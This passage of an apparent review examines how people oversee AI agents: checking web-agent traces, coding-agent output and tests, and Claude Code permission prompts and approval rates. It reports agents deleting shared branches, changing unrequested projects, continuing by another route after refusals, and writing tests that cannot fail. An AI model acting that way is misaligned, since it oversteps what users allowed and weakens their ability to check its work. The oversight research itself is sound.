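M₁ and M₂ are the averages for the original and new interfaces, SD is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. The first factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. When people found the error, they were 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. The difference is about 0.67 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

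The confidence intervals are wide. For the time taken to find errors, the interval runs from roughly 100 seconds faster to about eight seconds slower with the new interface. For accuracy, it includes both a medium-sized loss and a large gain, so the results are compatible with a real difference in either direction. In the table, only the interval for the effect on confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does.

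Even these intervals are probably too narrow for the rows that divide the answers by outcome, because the researchers treated those answers as independent when several could come from the same person. The people who found an error with one interface may also have faced easier errors, or been better at checking, than those who found one with the other. The faster error finding and higher confidence are therefore promising leads to test in a larger study.

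The published averages imply that people in this sample caught the same number of wrong outputs, 13 of 24, with the new interface as with the original trace. Overall accuracy rose slightly only because two people rejected a right output when they used the original trace and nobody did with the new interface.

The new interface may have made people's remaining mistakes harder to recover from. With the original trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong output (3.64 on average) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). Rechecking their least certain answers would have given them a good chance of finding the errors. With the new interface, average confidence was 4.82 when they accepted a wrong output and 4.71 when they accepted a right one, so low confidence was no longer a sign of error.

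Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the prominent green ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence. One participant accepted an answer because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Another distrusted the ticks because they seemed to signal complete certainty. People also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as calculations or whether a screenshot matched the text, and then missed a mistake elsewhere.

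Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar, since a person who looks up the answer doesn't depend on the trace. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, particularly for unimportant tasks. But as in the planning experiment, participants were judging other people's requests, not their own.

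### Detail, summary and missing work

A list of every action may contain the error, but few people will read it all, and a summary may leave out the one click that went wrong. The linked checklist is meant to avoid this problem by keeping the details and making them easier to reach. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) takes a similar approach for coding agents. It presents VibeTrace, an interface that divides each task into cards for its subtasks, which users can open to see individual actions. The cards also show running time, cost and the number of calls to a language model.

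Such statistics could give users a rough idea of where to look. In Mozannar and colleagues' tests on one set of web tasks, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and failed ones 237, probably because the agent tried several approaches when it struggled. The software measures the time, so the agent can't misreport it. But a long running time doesn't help users spot an agent that stops too early, and in the recipe task the agent failed by doing too little.

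Better navigation should also be judged by whether it helps users notice false statements in a trace. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people found key information in agents' traces. That skill is useful, but it wasn't enough for the participant with the pizza order, who had already found the relevant line, which was false.

Errors are hardest to find in a trace when the agent failed to look at something. When it did not scroll down to the recipes, there was no action to log, so a user could notice the gap only by knowing or suspecting that the page continued. In the third study, one task was to find which of Apple's directors had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined the board. The agent correctly named Susan Wagner but left out two others, and checking the names in its answer would not have revealed the omission.

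All 12 participants in that study felt the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. But a user with only a general suspicion doesn't know which page or name is missing. "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong," one participant said. Four thought they would still need a search engine to make sure nothing was missing.

A trace could show some of this missing work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose summarising dead ends and trying several paths to see whether they lead to different answers. Their yellow question mark already distinguishes information the agent failed to find from information that contradicts the answer. But no display can list everything an agent didn't do, and there may be a better source that the agent never came across.

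Assumptions are easier to manage than other omissions because the agent has chosen one option among several. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. It consistently assumed that the family lived out of state when it used the Seattle Aquarium website, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency. The agent's assumption seems to have depended on the website's layout. In the first study, only two people noticed the aquarium assumption, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

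The agent could ask about every such choice, but answering would soon take users more effort than the task was worth. It could also list its assumptions at the end, as the new interface does, and leave the user to judge which ones matter. Participants praised these lists, although two worried that a short or empty list meant the agent had overlooked something.

### Changing standards and plans

Checking is harder when the user's idea of a good result changes along the way, because the original request is no longer enough to judge the answer by. Some participants added dishes after seeing the menu, and others changed the format of the file they had asked for. The three people who noticed that aquarium prices varied by day each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

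People also decided afterwards what was good enough. One participant knew that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and was happy with that. Knowingly accepting an incomplete result like this isn't over-reliance.

An interface that lets people revise the plan as results come in suits this way of working. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes one for researchers who want an agent to search and summarise scientific papers. Users can edit the plan, assign steps to themselves or the agent, and run one step at a time. Before the next step uses the agent's results, they can also remove papers or add ones it missed. This gives users a chance to stop an early error from spreading and to fill gaps from their own knowledge.

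In a study with 16 researchers, people spent 33.6% of the session passively inspecting Cocoa's output, compared with 54.1% for a chat interface with the same agent. With Cocoa, they spent more time editing results and completing steps themselves. They rated it as easier to steer but did not find its output significantly more useful. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether people found errors, so the shorter inspection time could mean that checking was easier or that people did less of it.

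Participants deleted about 16% of the papers and other items that Cocoa's agent produced, which the researchers took as a sign that its results were reasonably precise. That is plausible, but participants would also have kept any unsuitable papers they didn't recognise as unsuitable. The experiment by He and colleagues showed that frequent editing doesn't mean users are catching mistakes.

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) tested collaboration with people who needed help with travel plans, data analysis or literature reviews. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, communication errors occurred in 65% of its cases with real users. In one comparison, participants rated the final result on a five-point scale. Such ratings allow for personal and changing preferences, but they can't reflect errors the user hasn't noticed. For example, a traveller who hasn't seen that the return flight from Lisbon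 leaves at 7:10 a.m. might give the booking full marks.

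## Defects that pass the tests: programmers checking a coding agent

Programmers can check an agent's code by running it, usually with tests that give the program an input and compare its output with the right answer. The result doesn't depend on how well the agent describes its work, so a failed test is a good reason to think something is wrong. Passing the tests is weaker evidence that the program is right, because they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

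In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects, which passed the tests provided. People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They seldom skipped checking altogether, but the checks they chose often could not have revealed the defect.

The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who recalled accepting its output without checking it carefully. Some did so on purpose, because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. People also checked less because the AI had been doing well, a familiar sign of complacency. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked carefully. One of them became more careful when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another user described long exchanges with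 an agent in which they contributed little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". But people can't recall errors they never noticed, so interviews can't show how often users miss errors this way.

### Checks that covered only the basics

In the experiment, each participant had the agent write six short Python functions, which are pieces of code that each do one job, such as adding up a bill. Six participants rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. The agent put its code straight into the file, where participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. They could also reopen the list of requirements at any time.

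Before handing over a function, participants had to get it through a set of automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers controlled what the agent produced:

- Two functions were correct and passed the checks.
- Two had a blatant defect. They failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem.
- Two had a silent defect. They broke a less obvious requirement or went wrong on an unusual input, but they passed the checks.

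The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement or handled every unusual case. Everyone got this warning, so the experiment can't show how much extra checking it prompted.

The design does make it possible to calculate what a pass was worth. Two of the six functions were correct at the start, so a function had a one in three chance of being right before anyone ran the checks. The two correct functions passed, but so did the two with silent defects, which left a function that passed at the first attempt with a one in two chance. The ratio used earlier for well-written plans applies here too:

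P(passes | right) / P(passes | wrong) = 1 / 0.5 = 2

This turns odds of 1 to 2 into odds of 1 to 1, entirely by ruling out the blatant defects. For silent defects alone the ratio was 1, so a pass gave no information about them. Participants did not know these proportions, and in ordinary work more of the code may be right from the start, but a pass still gives no information about a defect that the test can't detect.

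### A refund that never reached the total

One function was meant to add up what each club member owed. Approved charges should have increased the total, refunds should have reduced it, and cancelled charges should not have affected it. The agent's code treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them, so for a member with a charge of 40 and a refund of 40, it gave a total of 40 instead of zero.

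The table shows which tests would reveal this. The amounts are invented.

| Test | Right total | Total from the code | Reveals the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One charge of 40 | 40 | 40 | No |
| Charges of 40 and 25 | 65 | 65 | No |
| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 | No |
| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 | Yes |
| A charge of 40 and a refund of 15 | 25 | 40 | Yes |

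The test with the cancelled charge is sensible, because the requirements include cancellations and the code might have mishandled them. The code still gives the right total. A person could run dozens of tests like the first three and grow steadily more confident without learning whether the code handles refunds correctly.

Running a test with a refund isn't quite enough either. The code prints 40 without crashing or displaying a warning, so the person has to work out that 40 is wrong. They could also find the defect without a test, by reading the code with the rule about refunds in mind.

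Billing was the easiest of the six tasks. Across the tasks, the share of people who fixed the silent defect ranged from 75% to 8%, while average confidence hardly varied.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Class tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another was made earlier | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
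| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed status instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Lists a member in only one class, even if they attended several | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Room conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

In the room task, the function was supposed to merge overlapping classes. A class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 should have stayed separate, but the code merged them into one block from 9 to 11 because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only a test in which one class starts exactly when another ends can expose this defect, and a reader can easily miss the extra equals sign. The overall figure of 39% could have been much higher or lower with six different defects.

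### Where the checking stopped

Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed every attempt at a silent-defect task from participants' messages to the agent, test inputs, edits and, where necessary, video. Two researchers categorized a sample of the messages and test inputs and agreed on 75% of it, so the boundaries between some categories are a little rough. The table covers the 71 attempts with usable outcomes.

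| Stage | Attempts that got this far | What went wrong in those that failed here |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 23 checked only in a general way |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 examined a different risk from the one that mattered |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
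| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as reading and editing the code directly, which brings the total to 28. These two attempts are among the 65 with extra checking but not the 40 that examined a specific risk.

In more than half of the 43 failures, people checked only in a general way. For example, they reran the example that came with the task or asked the agent to "check" the code without mentioning anything in particular. When people examined a risk specific to the task, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 attempts, compared with two of the 25 attempts in which their extra checking was only general. Better programmers may also be more likely to think of specific risks, so the choice of check probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

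Interviews after the experiment suggest how the two kinds of checking came about. One participant ran the example and the required checks and assumed the solution was correct when both passed. Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases. By contrast, a participant working on the class tags noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters. They tried mixing them, and the code failed.

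Asking the agent to write tests isn't necessarily a mistake. A test of a charge and a refund works equally well whoever writes it, but the programmer has to know whether the tests that passed included one. Otherwise, they have left the agent to choose which problems to test for as well as to write the code.

A system can't tell whether people understood their test results just by counting tests. In the five attempts where people misread their evidence, their own output revealed the defect. A log would still show that they ran a relevant test before they handed over the code, just as it would for someone who understood the result.

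### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their confidence was therefore almost no help in identifying which code was safe to use.

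People took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference is not good evidence that longer checking finds more defects.

The same problem affects participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task in which they succeeded. They may have judged their effort accurately, but they gave that rating after finding a bug, which would make most people feel that they had been thorough.

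Typing was a poor sign of careful work. When people fixed the defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Participants also wore gaze-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither reliably indicated whether someone was about to miss a defect.

Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so even the advanced group missed many. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, as in the planning experiment.

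Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. One said they understood the expected output but not all of the code, so they accepted the code and ran the tests. Before coding agents, someone who knew little Python could not have produced much complicated Python to hand over. An agent lets them produce it but doesn't make them better at reviewing it.

### Learning to expect a trap

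After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then completed another three, which again included one silent defect.

| | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced revealing evidence | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect through such checks | 31% | 54% |
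| Fixed the defect by any route | 28% | 51% |

People were no more likely to check in the second round, but they were more likely to recognise and fix defects. These were the only statistically significant improvements after allowing for differences between tasks. People seem to have become better at noticing a wrong result. In the first round, they failed to recognise the defect in four of the 15 attempts that produced evidence of it, compared with one of 20 in the second.

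This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to everyday work. One participant who had failed a task in the first round said they suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly after that. Practice with the interface may also have helped. Few programmers get a marked list of the defects they missed, followed at once by similar tasks from the same source. For someone who has had no such feedback, the first-round figure of 28% is probably the better guide. Learning about their failures barely changed participants' average confidence on the silent-defect tasks, which fell from 4.17 to 4.09.

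Greater suspicion can also do harm. In the planning experiment, people who could edit a correct alarm plan often made it worse. Dissanayake and colleagues give no comparable figures for how often their participants damaged correct code, so it is unclear whether the second round made people better at telling good code from bad or just more willing to change code.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a blatant defect may also have made people more careful, and that one correct function was enough to undo the effect. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a blatant one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. They call the evidence suggestive, since only six people had a correct function in between.

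This explanation is doubtful for another reason. People who met the silent defect before the blatant one in each round fixed it 39% of the time. If a failure made people more careful only for a while, their success rate should later fall back to about 39%, not to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people less watchful than they were at first, or something about those six people and their tasks lowered the figure. Overall, people did about equally well before and after a blatant defect.

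Some features of the experiment should have made the defects easier to find than in ordinary programming. The functions were short enough to read in full, one in three contained a silent defect, and the instructions warned that the checks were incomplete. Other features could have made the defects harder to find. Participants had no stake in the fictional club, and one said they would have checked more in a task that mattered. In many real projects, programmers can also read the tests and see what they leave out, and a colleague may review the code before anyone uses it.

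### Passing tests in everyday development

Experienced developers also rely on passing tests, partly because reading an agent's code takes so long. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people who regularly used coding agents at work, most with at least seven years of programming experience. Interviewees said that code they had not written took more effort to understand, and that after each correction they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

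Some developers therefore treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One always asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because these were easier to review than the code. Failed tests showed the developers where to look, so they had no such guide when every test passed.

They also used other shortcuts. Some reviewed the plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it, although the Japan trip in the planning experiment shows that an agent can depart from a plan that reads well. Others skimmed the code, or trusted the agent when working with unfamiliar tools. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," he said. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit".

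One developer, however, read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Several developers were much less strict with prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair when an agent can write code faster than anyone can read it.

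The interviews show how these developers justified relying on tests, but not how many defects got through as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since become able to take on much longer tasks.

How much a developer can rely on passing tests depends on the tests. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents, uses real problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into such projects, reviewed agents' solutions without knowing who had written them.

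The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that had passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for how strict the maintainers were, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions that the projects had already adopted. They rejected some of the agents' solutions for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor style, so a rejected solution was not necessarily wrong. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to criticism.

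*UTBoost* (2025) made a narrower check, using a language model to generate additional tests, and found that the original tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems (5.2%). This lower percentage is compatible with the earlier one because a solution can pass every reasonable test of what it does and still be something a maintainer doesn't want.

### When the agent writes the tests

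Tests are a less independent check on code when the same agent writes both. If the agent misunderstands a rule about refunds, for example, it may write code that leaves them out of a total and then a test that expects that wrong total. It may also write a test that can never fail.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) is a benchmark that measures whether an agent's tests can tell working code from deliberately broken code. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming email. It chose the case in which the program has already seen all the messages, so the function should do nothing. When the benchmark replaced the whole function with an instruction to return zero, the test still passed because the broken version also did nothing.

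This was part of a pattern in which agents wrote many tests of what a function should do, but seldom tested what it should not do or what should stay unchanged. A developer who saw a long list of passing tests would have had little reason to suspect that others were missing.

Agent-written tests can still be part of a process that produces reliable programs. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their documentation. Before designing and writing each program, the agents turned its documentation into a checklist of required behaviour, wrote tests for each item, and added publicly available tests where these existed. When the documentation was unclear, a human decided what the program should do.

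The researchers then fed large amounts of random input to the new programs and to the latest human-written versions. The agents' programs were typically as reliable as the human ones, and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to get stuck, for example in an endless loop. This is good evidence that careful use of agents can produce robust software. But a program can withstand random input and still give wrong answers, as the billing function would if it ran without crashing or getting stuck but ignored every refund. Shafique and colleagues stress that the results depended heavily on the instructions and the person directing the work.

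### Judging the tests instead of the code

One developer in the interviews proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. If the tests captured everything the customer wanted, any code that passed them would be acceptable. Several researchers have suggested similar arrangements, because a test is usually much shorter than the code it covers. This works only if people can tell a correct test from an incorrect one.

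*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) examined whether programmers can tell if an assertion written by a language model is correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true, such as "the total equals the charges minus the refunds", and raises an error if it is not. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with a description and a model-written assertion about the result. They judged whether the assertion was correct, assuming that the function was.

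They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the wrong assertions. They did better than people in the planning experiment, who trusted flawed plans as often as correct ones, but their judgement would be a weak basis for approving code that nobody has read. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

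The largest gap was for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the incorrect assertion kept the repeats from the first list and required [1, 1]. Of the people who saw a correct assertion for this function, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the mistake.

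For most of the assertions, participants also saw a plain-English comment explaining the code, though not always accurately. Even accurate comments did not improve their judgements. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with an accurate comment, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). As with the explanations of factual answers, a fluent description could make people more confident without making them more accurate.

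Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience with programming, Python or assertions helped, although better Python programmers did better in the silent-defect experiment. The tasks may explain the difference, because skilled programmers have more ways to use their skill when they can run and repair code than when they judge a single line in a survey. The assertions also came from older models, and each concerned one short function. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but people would still have to recognise the remaining ones.

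The researchers then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. The programmers did well when they could compare the assertion with the description one requirement at a time. For example, they noticed when an assertion never checked that three numbers were integers, although the description required it. They struggled when every requirement seemed to be covered but the logic was slightly wrong. When they relied on a feeling about whether the assertion was right, they were mistaken in 7 of 12 cases.

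The most useful method was probably to look for an input that would break the assertion, as the refund breaks the billing code. But people mostly did this when they already had doubts. They used such an example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed a suspicion they had formed another way. People had no reason to search when an assertion looked right, which may also explain why the survey participants spent 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they rejected but only 97 on those they accepted.

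## Permission prompts in coding agents

Tests and code review examine the code an agent produces, but an agent can also do harm while producing it. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished program, so coding agents can show a permission prompt before they run a command or change a file. Users approve nearly all of these prompts. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, but when researchers inserted a clearly dangerous command, 86% of people approved it.

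### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

A prompt usually displays the command the agent is about to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents' access to files, points out that this is different from showing what the command will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. The prompt doesn't display those instructions, so the user has to open the file to judge the request. Uninformative prompts were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the paper examines, and automatic approval was a factor in 80.

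Even a prompt that described every effect of an action would cover only that action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example from its incident log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project, some on the developer's own computer and others on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete every match. Listing branches is harmless, and deleting old ones is roughly what the user asked for, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer. To catch this at a prompt for the deletion, the user would have had to remember their request, work out which branches matched the pattern and know who else was using them.

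Actions can also be acceptable one by one and still add up to more than the user wanted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but the agent also changed others. Another developer refused several requests, but the agent continued by a different route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route was consistent with the refusals. Refusing a prompt blocks only one action, even though the user may have wanted to rule out the whole approach.

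Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A permission prompt is best suited to catching a risky command, because that is the only one of these problems a user might recognise from a single action.

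### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of manual permission prompts, but gives no sample size, time period or definition for the figure. It appears to be the share of displayed prompts that users approved. It doesn't measure how many of the requests were harmful or show whether users read them.

A newer post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports an approval rate of 97%. The mix of users and requests may have changed, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful. Neither figure covers actions that ran without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The share of all agent actions that went ahead without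 a refusal must therefore have been higher than the approval rate.

Suppose an agent shows 1,000 prompts, of which 70 are harmful. All three of these invented reviewers approve 930.

| Reviewer | Harmless prompts approved (of 930) | Harmful prompts approved (of 70) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every prompt correctly | 930 | 0 | 93% |
| Approves 93% without looking | 865 | 65 | 93% |
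| Refuses only harmless prompts | 860 | 70 | 93% |

In general, the approval rate A is:

A = (1 − h)a₀ + h × a₁

Here h is the share of prompts that are harmful, and a₀ and a₁ are the shares of harmless and harmful prompts that the user approves. If harmful prompts outnumber refusals, users must have approved some harmful actions, but otherwise the approval rate can't show whether they did. If 200 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, 70 refusals would leave at least 130 harmful actions approved. If only ten were harmful, users might have refused all of them or none. The second case is probably closer to reality, since Anthropic says that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands.

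As with Anna and Ben's bookings, we could tell these reviewers apart only if we knew which requests were harmful. Recording how long users read a request and whether they opened a script before approving it would help separate people who never looked from people who looked and missed the problem. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because a user may refuse a safe command after changing their mind about the task.

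Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible. But users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another one, and people in the planning experiment often changed plans without finding the flaws.

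### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also reports an experiment that measured a₁ directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

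Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Ordinary users refuse 3% of requests, so the testers may have had some ability to tell dangerous requests from safe ones, although the two figures come from different groups. The result doesn't show how many testers read the command and missed the danger. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests that an attentive, knowledgeable reader could have recognised most of them as dangerous.

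Real developers may do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual review works badly, since it published the result in a post explaining why it was replacing most prompts with its automatic check. On the other hand, real requests are often less obviously dangerous than the ones in the test.

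The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with repetition wearing down attention. But the post doesn't say whether the dangerous command was timed at random, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

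Harmful actions also get through in real use. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the automatic check. These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary sessions, because the sample included only flagged ones. The comparison between modes is also uncertain, because a model graded the harm and users may have chosen different tasks for each mode.

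### Repetition, tiredness and experience

People can stop checking permission prompts because of habituation or fatigue, which are easy to confuse. Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated, such as a security warning. Fatigue comes from effort. A rested user can still be habituated, so a break might restore a tired user's attention but do little for someone who has learned to click through prompts.

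Fan, Liu and colleagues (*When Help Hurts*, 2026) measured the effort of checking AI-generated code. They gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared working unaided with three ways of using the same language model. The assistants reduced workload, sped people up and made their code more correct. But people also had to check and repair the model's output, and the researchers built an index of this verification load from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. The index partly accounted for increases in stress and fatigue from task to task. The participants were checking code in a single session, not approving an agent's actions, so the study supports only the general point that AI help can save work and still leave users more tired from checking.

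Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners specifically about permission prompts. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people, half of whom worked in Sweden, and based a survey on the findings. They recruited unpaid volunteers through industry contacts and social media. Of 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Statement | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
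| I pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim requests | 33.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| My attention is limited or has declined | 25.2% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |

(The wording here is a paraphrase.) The 25.2% represents 27 volunteers and is based on their own descriptions of their attention, not on a measurement of it. Another question in the same survey produced a higher figure for declining care. Many more people said they paid close attention than said they read requests carefully, so some of them must mean something less than reading by "attention". The researchers think the number who have become less careful is probably an underestimate.

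The interviews suggest how the decline happens. One developer had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third found reading the requests exhausting. Some also mentioned deadlines. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since a person who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been in a hurry.

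As people gain experience with Claude Code, they use full automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached 750. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops) for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

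That reading is reasonable, but interruptions are only a rough sign of oversight. A user who approves every action has less need to interrupt, so the increase may partly reflect users moving away from approving each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some people interrupted because they already had what they needed.

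### When skipping a check makes sense

None of this shows that users ought to read every prompt. Checking takes time, and most requests are harmless. On a simple cost-benefit view, a check is worth making when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the chance the check would reveal the error, L is the loss the user could then avoid, and c is the time and effort of checking. All the figures below are invented, with losses expressed as time.

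Suppose an agent asks to reformat a file in a project that keeps earlier versions. The change has a 2% chance of being wrong, a check would catch half of such errors, and restoring the file would take ten minutes. Checking would save an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 seconds, or six seconds. If the check takes 20 seconds, the user is better off skipping it.

Suppose the agent asks to delete customer records that have no backup. The chance of an error is only 1%, and the check again reveals half of errors, but rebuilding the records would take 100 hours. The check would save an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × 6,000 minutes, or 30 minutes, which is much more than the five minutes it takes. The deletion is less likely to be wrong than the reformatting, but the user can't undo it.

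Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how likely it is to catch an error. If the user doesn't understand the deletion command and would notice only one error in 20, the expected benefit falls to three minutes, which is less time than the check takes. Approving the deletion would still carry an expected loss of an hour, so the user should find a better check or make a backup first.

A developer may face hundreds of prompts in a day. For 199 requests like the reformatting and one like the deletion, checking everything would take about 71 minutes and save about 50 minutes. Glancing at each request for two seconds and checking only the deletion would take about 12 minutes and save 30 minutes. Selective checking is therefore better, as long as a glance is enough to find the request that needs checking. Many practitioners say they work roughly this way. In Salerno and colleagues' survey,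 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or obtain higher privileges.

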